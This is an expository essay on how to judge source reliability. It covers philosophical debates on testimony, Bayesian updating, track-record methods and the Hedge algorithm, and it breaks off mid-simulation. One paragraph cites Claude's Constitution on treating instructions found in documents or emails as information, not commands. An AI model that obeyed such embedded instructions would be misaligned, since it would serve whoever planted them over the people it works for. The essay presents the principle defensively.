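# Which sources to trust: policies for judging reliability, and how the best policy depends on the environment

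## What a source's report is worth

People get most of their beliefs from sources such as conversation, books, news reports and instruments. They can seldom check what they learn this way, so they need a way to decide how much to believe each source. Philosophers study this as the problem of testimony, and psychologists study it as source credibility. Both ask which ways of deciding lead to accurate beliefs, and the answer depends a good deal on the person's environment.

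John Locke described a simple case in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1690). A Dutch ambassador told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes grew so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's earlier strange stories because he took him for a sober and fair man, "but now I am sure you lie." The king had to judge both the claim and the speaker, and he was wrong about both.

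It is less clear that the king reasoned badly. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a reader called Anna who sees a remote acquaintance on social media endorse the claim that vaccinating children causes autism. Anna believes the opposite, so she thinks less of the acquaintance. She reasons as the king did, but her belief is correct. Neither of them can tell whether their own belief is the mistaken one, so a single good or bad result is little evidence of how well their way of judging works. It should be judged by its results across all the claims and speakers a person meets.

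A *source* is anything that issues reports an agent may believe, such as a person, a document, a thermometer or a website. Its *reliability* is the probability that its report is correct, given how things are. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (1994) similarly writes that to call a speaker trustworthy is to say that "what she says will be true". *Trust* is the agent's own estimate of a source's reliability, and it may be far off, as the king's was. This narrow sense of trust is common in formal work, though other philosophers mean something richer by the word. A *trust policy* is a rule for how far to believe a report and how to revise trust in its source.

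### Competence, honesty and obedience

A speaker may give a false report because he does not know the truth, or because he knows it and says something else. Locke listed witnesses' "integrity" and "skill" as separate things to weigh. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) similarly separates trustworthiness from expertise in a probabilistic model of arguments from expert opinion.

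The two combine in a simple way. Suppose a source forms the right opinion on a yes-or-no question with probability *c*, and states its opinion with probability *h*, otherwise stating the opposite. Its report is correct if it is right and honest, or if it is mistaken and lies:

reliability = *c* × *h* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *h*)

A source whose competence and honesty are both 0.9 has a reliability of 0.82. An expert with a competence of 0.9 who always lies has a reliability of 0.10. But someone whose opinions are no better than coin tosses has a reliability of 0.50 however honest he is, so only a competent source can mislead people consistently. The same calculation applies to second-hand reports. If a laboratory test is right 90% of the time and a doctor passes on its result correctly 95% of the time, the patient hears the truth 86% of the time.

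The worth of a single report depends only on the source's overall reliability, but knowing whether a source lacks skill or honesty helps predict how reliable its later reports will be. Skill usually varies with the subject, so a poor chemist may still be an excellent guide to restaurants. Honesty usually varies with the speaker's interests, so a salesman may be accurate about everything except his own goods. The king in Locke's story also overlooked this distinction. Even if the claim about ice had been false, the ambassador might have been repeating a tale he believed.

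A trust policy covers only whether to believe a source, which is a separate question from whether to obey it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic sets out how its AI model Claude should act, applies this distinction to documents, search results and the output of software tools. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool and should be sceptical of unreliable websites, but it should treat instructions in any such material as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email containing an instruction, Claude should take note that the instruction is there and then act on the guidance of the people it works for. An agent can therefore believe everything in a document without following its instructions.

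### Bayes' rule for a report

Probability theory has a standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, Bayes' rule, and Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how it applies to the word of a source. The rule is easiest to use with odds, that is, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the claim and R for the source's report that H is true. Then:

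P(H given R) / P(not-H given R) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(R given H) / P(R given not-H)]

The term on the left is the odds that the claim is true after the report, and the first term on the right is the odds before it. The last term is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

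Suppose a hearer gives a claim a probability of 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4, and a source then says it is true. The source is right 80% of the time, whether a claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so the odds become 1 to 1 and the hearer should now give the claim a probability of 0.50. This is lower than the source's 80% accuracy because, of 100 such claims, only 20 are true and 80 are false. The source affirms 16 of the true ones and 16 of the false ones, so half of the claims it affirms are true.

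The same calculation applies to the king of Siam. If he gave solid water one chance in a thousand and thought the ambassador was right nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio was 9, and he should still have thought solid water less than 1% likely after hearing the report. His disbelief was reasonable, but he was wrong because his experience of water was misleading.

The likelihood ratio also shows why a source with high accuracy can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains one day in twenty, a forecaster who predicts a dry day every day is right 95% of the time, but the forecast is as probable before a wet day as before a dry one, so its likelihood ratio is 1. This is why the makers of a medical test record two figures. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) uses the example of a pregnancy test. The hit rate is the share of pregnant women who test positive,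 and the false-positive rate is the share of other women who do. The hit rate divided by the false-positive rate is the likelihood ratio of a positive result. A single number for reliability is enough only when a source is equally good at affirming truths and denying falsehoods, as in the examples that follow.

### When the source is a stranger

Hearers rarely know a speaker's reliability. What they may have is a rough idea of the kinds of speaker about. In that case they can average: take the probability of the report from each kind of source, weight it by how common that kind is, and add up. Suppose that 70% of sources are right 90% of the time, and that the other 30% are *randomisers*, whose reports are unrelated to the truth and so come out right half the time. A stranger's effective reliability is then

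0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.78

If the other 30% are instead liars who are right only 10% of the time, the sum is

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66

The change looks modest, but it nearly halves the likelihood ratio. The table gives the result for the hearer who starts at 0.20.

| Source who affirms the claim | Reliability | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known good source | 0.90 | 9 | 0.69 |
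| Stranger, 30% randomisers about | 0.78 | 3.5 | 0.47 |
| Stranger, 30% liars about | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.33 |
| Known randomiser | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Known liar | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Doubt about the source also limits how far a report can raise belief. If the good sources in the first mixture were perfect instead of 90% right, one report from a source known to be good would settle the matter. One report from a stranger would raise belief only to 0.59, because the stranger might still be a randomiser. Hahn and colleagues describe how, as the evidence in a message gets stronger, belief approaches certainty if the source is fully reliable but levels off well short of it if the source is only partly reliable.

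These sums assume that a randomiser affirms the claim half the time. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, whose model of sources Merdes and colleagues examine, leave that probability open, and it can matter a lot. Suppose a randomiser would make this particular claim only one time in ten, because there are many other things to say. The likelihood ratio for a stranger's report then rises from 3.5 to 6.6, and the hearer's probability for the claim should be 0.62 instead of 0.47. A specific claim that is unlikely to be made by chance is therefore better evidence than a plain yes, provided that the bad sources really are random. If a liar has a reason to push that very claim, it is worse evidence than a plain yes.

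### Reliable, random and anti-reliable sources

The last two rows of the table show a randomiser and a liar, which a hearer should treat differently. A randomiser's report leaves the hearer's belief at 0.20, while a report from a known liar lowers it to 0.03. The liar is *anti-reliable*, meaning wrong more often than chance, and Merdes and colleagues point out that such a source still has "a lawful relationship with the truth". If the hearer reverses the reports, a liar who is wrong 90% of the time becomes as useful as an honest source who is right 90% of the time. Reversing a randomiser's reports gives the hearer no information. A source can also be anti-reliable without bad intent, as when a thermometer reads hot for cold because its scale was fitted upside down.

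Suppose that the stranger looks into the matter afresh several times and says yes each time. If the bad sources are randomisers, this is strong evidence, since a randomiser would soon have contradicted himself. Two affirmative reports together have a likelihood ratio of 7.8, and further ones raise it. If the bad sources are liars, the ratio is 1.9 after one report and 2.3 after two, and it barely rises after that. It can never pass 7 to 3, the proportion of good sources to liars, because a liar is as consistent as an honest expert. However many reports the hearer gets, his probability for the claim never exceeds 0.37. Because repetition doesn't expose liars, an agent dealing with them needs evidence from outside the reports. It can wait to see what turns out true, or it can compare the reports with what it already believes, revising its trust and its belief together.

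### What makes one policy better than another

The usual measure is *squared error*, also known as the Brier score. It is the squared difference between a degree of belief and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A belief of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, while a belief of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The best policy by this measure is the one with the lowest average score over many claims.

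Where an agent knows how good its evidence is, the contest is over. As Hahn and colleagues note in their 2024 paper, Bayes' rule then gives the lowest expected squared error. Trust policies differ over what to do when the agent does not know, and a short formula shows what is at stake. Take a claim that is as likely true as false, and one report from a source of reliability *r* whom the hearer trusts to degree *t*. The expected squared error is

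*r* × (1 − *r*) + (*t* − *r*)²

The first term depends only on the source's accuracy, so no policy can remove it. The second is the penalty for misplaced trust, and it grows with the square of the gap between the hearer's trust and the source's accuracy. A hearer who gives every report a probability of 0.66 scores about 0.15 with a source who is right 90% of the time, which is much better than the 0.25 he would get by ignoring the source. With a liar who is right 10% of the time, he scores about 0.40, which is much worse than the 0.25 he would get by ignoring the liar.

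The formula also gives the value of telling sources apart. In the mixture with randomisers, a hearer who treats every stranger as 0.78 reliable has an expected error of 0.172, while one who can tell which strangers are randomisers has an expected error of 0.138. With liars in place of randomisers, telling them apart reduces the error from 0.224 to 0.090. That reduction is about four times as large, but liars are also harder to detect.

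Over many reports, knowing whether a source is usually right matters more than knowing exactly how often it is right. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, but a cautious hearer assumes it is right only 60% of the time. The claim is true, and the hearer again starts by giving it a probability of 0.20. After twenty independent reports, sixteen of them correct, he gives it a probability of 0.97. If the source is instead wrong 80% of the time and he still assumes it is right 60% of the time, twenty reports, sixteen of them wrong, leave him at 0.002, almost certain that a true claim is false. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to identify both conditions in which misjudging the evidence still leads to accurate beliefs and conditions in which no strategy helps.

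Besides squared error, another sensible way to judge a policy is by the decisions it leads to. Some mistakes do more harm than others, and by this measure the best policy is the one whose decisions do the least harm. For example, a person who smells nothing but hears from a neighbour that there is a gas leak should leave the house whether their belief in the leak is 0.33 or 0.47, so a policy that produces the more accurate of these two beliefs has no advantage here.

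On either measure, the ranking of policies can change with the *environment*, the features of the world that determine how well a policy does. These include the share of bad sources, whether those sources are randomisers or liars, and the costs of believing a falsehood and of rejecting a truth, which may be very unequal. The agent may learn the truth quickly and often, like the maker of a pregnancy test, or never, like a juror who hears one witness on one crime. If the truth stays hidden, much depends on how much the agent knew beforehand. Reliability may also change, and the faster it changes (its *volatility*), the sooner an old track record becomes out of date. Agreement among several sources is worth most under *independence*, where, given the truth, one source's error makes another's no more likely. It is worth much less if the sources have been talking to each other or reading the same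 newspaper. Finally, some sources, unlike a thermometer, adapt to the people who judge them. A swindler who knows that his victim judges by past record has every reason to be truthful for a year or two before cheating him.

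## Believing by default, or asking for reasons first

The simplest trust policy is to believe every report unless there is reason to doubt it. The main alternative is to believe a report only when there is positive reason to think its source is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares two ways of learning that one's team won last night. The hearer is plainly justified in believing the news if it comes from a friend known to be reliable about sport. It is less clear whether he is justified in believing it if it comes from a stranger.

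*Credulism*, or non-reductionism, is the view that a hearer may believe a stranger unless there is reason not to. *Reductionism* is the view that the hearer needs positive reasons first. The name comes from the idea that these reasons reduce to the hearer's own perception, memory and inference, so testimony needs no special principle. Both sides accept a friend's word and reject a known liar's, so the choice between them matters most for sources the hearer knows little about.

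### Reid, Coady and Burge on believing by default

In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held that God gave people a tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe what others say, which he called the principle of credulity. Human judgement, he wrote, is "by nature inclined to the side of belief". Without this inclination, he argued, people would have to examine every statement they heard, and most could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of them. He also argued that if people learned from experience to believe others, children would believe least, because they have the least experience. Instead, he observed, children believe nearly everything, and experience teaches them caution.

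The philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has enough first-hand experience to show that testimony is reliable. Few people have watched a birth, examined the circulation of the blood or checked a map of the world against the coastlines, yet they accept reports about all three. It would be circular for a reductionist to appeal to the experience of mankind instead, because each person knows of that experience mostly from testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists this as the problem of an "insufficient inductive base".

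Coady also argued that any community with a public language must produce a fair amount of true testimony. He imagined explorers meeting Martians whose reports bear no relation to the facts. The explorers could never work out what the Martians' words meant, because they could not match words to things.

The American philosopher Tyler Burge went further and argued that the right to believe others does not rest on experience. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, quotes Burge's Acceptance Principle, under which a person may accept as true whatever he is told if he understands it and has no stronger reason to reject it. Burge reasoned that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational speaker, and that reason aims at truth. He compared testimony to memory. Someone working through a long proof relies on his memory of the earlier steps and does not need separate evidence that his memory is good before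 continuing.

### Hume and Fricker on asking for reasons

David Hume argued in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people trust witnesses only because they have observed "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses", so trust should vary with experience. He listed several grounds for suspicion: the witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have a stake in what they claim, or speak too hesitantly or too forcefully.

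He applied this to miracles, writing that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. Bayes' rule makes this maxim precise. If the event has a prior probability of one in a million, a report needs a likelihood ratio of about a million to make it more likely than not. Even if the witness would certainly report the event if it happened, there must be less than one chance in a million that he would report it if it had not. Hume thought that an Indian prince, in a position much like that of Locke's king of Siam, "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first accounts of frost.

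The Welsh philosopher Richard Price objected that people rightly believe newspapers about events as improbable as miracles, such as the result of a lottery. Suppose there are ten million tickets, and the newspaper prints a wrong number 1% of the time. Any given number had one chance in ten million of winning, yet a reader who sees it in print should be 99% sure that it won. A misprint could have produced any of the other numbers, so it was very unlikely to produce this one. The example is consistent with Hume's maxim, because a false report of that particular number is less probable than its winning. Hume thought miracles were different because people enjoy surprise and wonder, and so are quite likely to invent them.

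Fricker, the best-known modern reductionist, argues in *Against Gullibility* against the thesis that a hearer has a "presumptive right" to assume that any speaker is trustworthy, without investigating, unless he is aware of strong evidence to the contrary. She calls this thesis "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She thinks hearers should instead monitor speakers. A hearer monitors a speaker if he would notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness. This doesn't require vetting everyone. He may do it without thinking about it, and may be able to say afterwards only that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal".

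Fricker still allows hearers some defaults. They may assume a speaker is sincere if they watch for signs of deceit and find none. They may also assume he is competent on matters that people nearly always get right, such as his own name, what he had for breakfast or a familiar object in front of him. On other subjects they need specific knowledge of his abilities and circumstances. In everyday conversation her policy therefore gives much the same results as credulism, but the two differ sharply over a stranger's opinion on medicine or the stock market.

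### Three premises and three objections

Credulists commonly defend their policy by arguing that hearers cannot check most reports, that most reports are true, and that a hearer who filters reports badly will reject more true reports than false ones. Reductionists have a reply to each argument.

**Fricker argues that hearers can often confirm that a speaker is trustworthy.** She is answering the credulist argument that people often gain knowledge from testimony but generally cannot confirm for themselves that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must have a right to trust without confirmation. She accepts the first premise but rejects the second, which she thinks credulists find plausible because they confuse two projects. Global reduction would show that testimony in general is reliable without relying on any testimony. She agrees that this is hopeless, since children acquire their language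 and their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. Local reduction needs only evidence that this speaker is right on this occasion, which hearers often have.

Other philosophers also think hearers have more evidence than credulists allow. Faulkner (2002), in *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony*, argues that hearers draw on beliefs about the type of testimony, the situation, the speaker's character and the truth of the claim. Goldman suggests that even small children have some evidence. A child hears an adult talk about the cat, sees the cat, and sees that the adult is looking at it too. The child may learn from this that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know.

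A credulist can reply that most of an adult's background beliefs came from testimony. Fricker grants this but thinks it harmless, because she holds that people can only criticise some of their beliefs by drawing on the rest. Her answer is enough for an adult choosing a trust policy, who already has those beliefs and can use them, but it will not satisfy someone who wants testimony justified without relying on beliefs that came from it.

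One argument for believing by default is that most reports are true. Reid thought that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. Fricker replies that false statements are quite common on some subjects, and that if a significant share of reports are false, a hearer should not infer that a report is true merely because someone made it. She calls testimony a "rag-bag category", and an average over all of it can mislead. Suppose that four-fifths of what a person hears concerns everyday matters and is right 99% of the time, while the rest concerns harder yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely beforehand, and is right only 54% of the time. Then 90% of all reports are true, but a hearer who gives every report a 90% chance of being true has an expected squared error of 0.38 on the harder questions. If he ignored the reports on those questions, his expected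 squared error would be 0.25.

If a hearer believes a stranger because most speakers tell the truth, he is inferring from a general fact, as reductionists say he should. Fricker therefore separates the presumptive right from the claim that speakers mainly tell the truth. A philosopher may use the claim to argue for the right, but a hearer who has the right does not need the claim.

**A bad filter loses more truths than falsehoods.** If nine reports in ten are true, a hearer who rejects reports at random rejects nine truths for every falsehood. This is a strong argument for credulism if people are bad at telling which reports to reject. Fricker assumes that they are fairly good at it, at least when judging honesty. She writes that few people are expert dissemblers and that a speaker's manner very often betrays insincerity.

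Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, tests this assumption against psychologists' research on lie detection, in which most people do little better than chance. He concludes that monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust, and that the beliefs it produces are no more sensitive to the truth. In his view, Fricker overestimates both the faults of blind trust and the merits of monitoring.

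Despite his title, Michaelian is not a credulist. He accepts a version of Fricker's argument that hearers need a reduction, but denies that monitoring gives them one. Together these claims seem to imply that people get no knowledge from testimony. He settles on a milder pessimism because research has found that, outside the laboratory, people discover lies less from the speaker's manner and more from other people and physical evidence.

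His objection damages the part of Fricker's policy that depends on spotting liars by their manner more than the part that concerns competence. Fricker says that honest mistakes are hard to detect in a speaker's behaviour, and that a hearer usually needs to know something about the speaker's talents and failings. A hearer can also filter testimony without judging the speaker's manner, for example by discounting a stranger's medical advice because few strangers know medicine.

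### Zollman's simulation

These arguments mostly concern a single hearer. Kevin Zollman, in *Modeling the social consequences of testimonial norms* (2015), used a computer simulation to compare policies in a community whose members learn from one another. Each agent must choose which other members to trust. Credulist agents trust others without trying to judge their reliability, while reductionist agents seek out the more reliable members. The important case is the "subjective" reductionists, who must judge reliability by their own beliefs.

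In many plausible conditions the credulists did better, though they were only slightly more accurate. They also formed larger and more varied networks. The subjective reductionists tended to form cliques of like-minded agents, and the information circulating in a clique could be mostly accurate or mostly inaccurate.

An agent who judges sources by how often they agree with her can end up preferring the worse ones. Suppose she is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and her errors are unrelated to those of her sources. She will agree with a source who is right 90% of the time on 58% of questions (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), and with a source who answers at random on 50%, so she would need many questions to tell them apart. If she is right on only 40% of questions, she will agree with the excellent source 42% of the time and with the random one 50% of the time, so she will prefer the random one.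 She will agree even more often, 58% of the time, with a source who is wrong on 90% of questions. A credulist who picks sources without regard to agreement avoids this error, but also gives up the benefit of judging well.

Hahn and colleagues found a related effect in simulated agents who reason well and care only about accuracy. A common strategy for judging sources polarised the agents, as did communication through a social network, and each strengthened the other's effect. The effect grew with the size of the network.

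Zollman's result supports credulism only against agents who judge sources poorly. A reductionist who can check independently which sources have been right has no reason to drift into a clique, and can do better than someone who trusts at random. Credulism also doesn't protect agents when bad sources are common, because an agent who trusts without judging gets sources of average quality. The structure of the network matters too. *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities* (Mayo-Wilson, 2013) compares such rules when messages can get garbled along the way, and credulous agents then suffer more if the community is insular.

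### How a novice can choose between experts

Believing by default does not help when two sources contradict each other, because a hearer cannot believe both. Goldman examines the hardest version of this problem, in which a novice must choose between two apparent experts and has no opinions in their field, or none he trusts. He identifies five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

The novice can listen to the experts' *arguments*. Many of their premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only an expert can tell whether they are true. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, and may infer that the first knows more. This inference is reasonable but risky, because a quick and fluent reply can come from practice at debating as well as from deep knowledge, and witnesses in court have often had coaching.

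He can also look for *agreement* among other experts. Goldman's warning is about a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let X and Y stand for two experts' endorsements of a claim H. The likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is

[P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)]

The first factor is the weight of X's endorsement alone. If Y always follows X, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X 80% of the time, whether H is true or false. Y's endorsement adds weight only if he had some chance of noticing an error that X missed, for example by running his own experiment or looking critically at X's reasons. A novice often cannot tell whether Y had that chance. When experts are divided, a smaller group who think for themselves may therefore be better evidence than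 a larger group who copy one another.

*Credentials* and ratings come from people who have assessed the experts. Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, since a university awards degrees to students who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic facts that its teachers endorse. If a whole field is mistaken, its degrees go to people who have learned its mistakes. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions valued credentials highly even though their expertise was very doubtful.

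Evidence about *interests and biases* is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, but a novice who knows only who paid for a study has good reason to take that into account. This evidence doesn't help the novice when the two experts both have something to gain, or when an entire field shares a bias, such as exaggerating its results to attract funding, because there is then no unbiased expert for comparison.

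Goldman thinks that *track records* may be the best evidence of an expert's reliability. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers even if he could not have worked them out himself, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a car owner who cannot repair an engine can tell whether it runs after the mechanic has finished. Repeated success on questions with thousands of possible answers is very unlikely to be luck. However, novices can seldom get the record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate how often each expert witness has been right.

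A few verified experts can still help a novice judge many others, because he can give some credit to the people they trained or recommend. *The emergent basis of expert trust* describes a simulation in which agents don't even need to reason about track records. They come to trust the successful members of their community through simple learning from their own interactions, and they do better still when they pool information about reputations.

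### What divides the two sides

Part of the dispute is about justification, which no simulation can settle. Suppose a credulist and a reductionist believe the same stranger about the time of the next train, and he is right. They may still disagree about what entitles them to believe him. Fricker thinks a person knows something only if he can defend his belief, and that "someone told me so" is not a sufficient defence. Credulists think it is, as long as there is no reason to doubt the speaker. *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms* rejects Faulkner's later view that a hearer's attitude of trust can itself justify relying on a speaker, and argues that the justification comes from the speaker's trustworthiness.

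The rest of the dispute is empirical. Mayo-Wilson observes that concerns about reliability lie behind several of these debates, even where philosophers do not say so. A policy's reliability depends on the hearer's surroundings. Fricker accepts this for her own defaults, and lets hearers presume sincerity, and competence on everyday matters, only in a community where nearly all apparently sincere statements are sincere and people are nearly always right about such matters. She thinks a language could survive without either condition, since people use it for much besides passing on accurate information. Coady's argument about the Martians shows at most that some of what people say must be true, which is compatible with a great deal of falsehood.

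Burge's and Fricker's views differ on a newcomer who doesn't know that he has arrived in a place where strangers usually lie. Under Burge's principle, he is entitled to believe the first person he meets because he has no reason yet to doubt that person, while on Fricker's view he is not, because the facts that would support believing by default do not hold there. Either way, most of what he comes to believe will be false until he changes his policy.

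## Trusting a source for its track record

The subjective reductionists in Zollman's simulation went wrong because they judged other people by their own beliefs. An agent can avoid this by waiting to learn what was true and then counting how often each source was right. This policy is called *outcome-based updating*. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives the example of a pregnancy test, which people judge by comparing its results with who later turns out to have been pregnant.

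### Counting hits and misses

The agent does not know the source's reliability, so he spreads his probability over all the values it might have between 0 and 1. If he has no idea at the start, he treats every value as equally likely. After each outcome he applies Bayes' rule. The result is always a *Beta distribution*, a curve whose shape depends only on the number of hits and the number of misses. Its average is the agent's trust:

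trust = (hits + 1) / (hits + misses + 2)

A source with 8 correct reports in 10 therefore gets a trust score of 9/12, or 0.75. This is slightly below its success rate of 0.80 because a flat starting point has the same effect as adding one imaginary correct report and one imaginary incorrect one. These matter less as real reports accumulate.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed this rule for rating traders on the internet. Customers can pool their experience of a trader by adding up their counts, as long as nobody counts the same transaction twice. Jøsang and Ismail also give less weight to customers with poor reputations, and to old transactions, since a trader may change.

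An agent who knows something about the sources around him should start from that knowledge instead of a flat distribution. Suppose he knows that 70% of sources are right 90% of the time and the other 30% are randomisers. A source that has been right 8 times out of 10 is then about ten times as likely to be a good source as a randomiser, and his trust in it should be 0.86 instead of the 0.75 that a flat distribution gives.

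A single count can also hide what kind of mistakes a source makes. For example, a forecaster who predicts a dry day every day is wrong only when it rains. Keeping one count for when the claim was true and another for when it was false reveals this, and together the two counts give the likelihood ratio.

### How long a record needs to be

The table shows what an agent with a flat prior learns from track records of different lengths, each 80% correct. The last column compares the hypothesis that the source is good (right 80% of the time) with the hypothesis that it is only fair (right 60% of the time).

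| Record | Trust | Range containing 95% of the probability | Odds that the source is good, not fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.71 | 0.36 to 0.96 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 97 to 1 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 | about 9,400 to 1 |

Ten outcomes are weak evidence of which of two sources is better. If a good source and a fair one that is right 60% of the time each answer ten questions, the fair one does at least as well 22% of the time. With a hundred questions, that falls to about 0.1%. But if the weaker source is right 75% of the time, it still does at least as well in 22% of cases, even with a hundred questions.

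Probability forecasts are no easier to compare. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of scoring better after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400.

Luck matters even more when an agent picks the best record out of many. If 200 people toss coins to answer ten yes-or-no questions, on average about two of them will get nine or more right. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated forecasting tournaments with many contestants and found that the winner is less likely to be one of the best forecasters than one would intuitively expect.

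Short records are much more useful to an agent who only wants to know how far to believe one source. If every level of reliability is equally likely beforehand, the expected penalty for misplaced trust falls from 0.083 before any outcomes to 0.014 after ten, a reduction of five-sixths, and to 0.002 after a hundred.

### Hedge: following many sources at once

An agent with many sources may care less about exactly how reliable each one is than about doing nearly as well as the best of them. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduces this problem with a gambler who keeps losing on horses and decides to let his friends bet for him. He doesn't know which friend will win most, so he divides his money among them and changes the split as the season goes on. He wants to win nearly as much as he would have by giving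 everything to the luckiest friend.

Their method is an algorithm called Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. The agent gives each of his *N* sources a weight of 1. On each question he picks a source at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and follows its answer. When he learns the truth, he updates every weight:

new weight = old weight × e^(−*η* × loss)

The loss is 1 if the source was wrong and 0 if it was right, and *η* (eta) sets how sharply the agent punishes errors. With 10 sources and 1,000 questions, the standard choice of *η* is 0.136, so each error multiplies a source's weight by 0.87. If seven of ten equally weighted sources say yes and the truth is no, the seven's share of the total weight falls from 70% to 67%. These reductions compound, so a source that has made five more errors than another has about half its weight, and one that has made twenty more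 has about a fifteenth.

*Regret* is the agent's expected number of errors minus the number the best single source makes. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove an upper bound on regret by tracking the total weight of all the sources.

1. The total starts at *N*. At the end it is at least as large as the weight of the best source, which is e^(−*ηL*\*) if that source made *L*\* errors.
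2. The total shrinks whenever sources err, and it shrinks most when the sources with the most weight err, which is also when the agent is likely to be wrong. If the agent expects *L* errors over *T* questions, the final total is at most *N* × e^(−*ηL* + *η*²*T*/8).
3. Combining these two facts and taking logarithms gives *L* − *L*\* ≤ (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8.

A small *η* makes the first term large, because the agent is slow to abandon bad sources. A large *η* makes the second term large, because he overreacts to chance. The best compromise is *η* = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which gives

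regret ≤ √((*T* ln *N*) / 2)

With 10 sources and 1,000 questions, the agent can expect at most about 34 more errors than the best source. This limit grows slowly with the number of sources, reaching only 59 with 1,000 sources. It also grows more slowly than the number of questions, so with 10 sources the limit on the extra error rate falls from 3.4 percentage points over 1,000 questions to 0.34 over 100,000.

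**The guarantee holds even if the sources' reliability changes, their errors are correlated or they are dishonest.** Freund and Schapire allow an adversary to choose the losses after seeing the agent's weights. Hedge differs most from following the source with the best record in such cases. Suppose that on every question the source with the best record so far is wrong and the other nine are right. After 1,000 questions each source has made 100 errors, but an agent who always followed the leader has made 1,000. An agent using Hedge would expect to make at most 134.

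The agent does need to learn the truth after each question, and to choose *η* as above he must know the number of questions in advance. He can avoid needing to know the number by lowering *η* as he goes. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, give a version whose limit is √(*T* ln *N*) for a sequence of any length, or 48 errors in the example. They also note that no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth in the worst case.

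The agent can lose much less in easier cases. If he knows that one of his ten sources is never wrong, he can follow the majority of the sources that have not yet made a mistake. Each time he is wrong, at least half of those sources drop out, so he makes at most three mistakes.

**An agent can meet the guarantee and still be wrong often.** If the best source is wrong on 450 of 1,000 questions, the agent may be wrong on 484, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. The guarantee is also weak at the start, since it allows 3.4 extra errors over ten questions. And the comparison is only with the best single source, although a combination of sources might do better.

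The agent can partly make up for this by adding entries to his list. He can enter each of the ten sources twice, once unchanged and once with its answers reversed, so that if a source consistently lies, its reversed copy will earn a high weight. This raises the limit only from 34 errors to 39. He can also enter the majority opinion as a source.

### Deference without calculation

Hedge and the Beta rule both require an agent to keep a record of each source's past accuracy. In *The emergent basis of expert trust*, Igor Douven and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte ask whether a community can find its experts without such records. They used answers from 376 Americans, who had each given probabilities for 1,200 general-knowledge claims, such as that the first handheld calculator was built before 1975. Half of the claims were true.

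A simulation represented each participant as an agent with an urn containing one ball for every member of the community, including himself. In each round, an agent picks a claim at random and draws a ball to decide whom to consult. The program then reveals the truth and compares the squared error of the agent's answer with that of the other person's. If the other person's answer was better, the agent adds another ball with that person's name. Otherwise, he adds one with his own.

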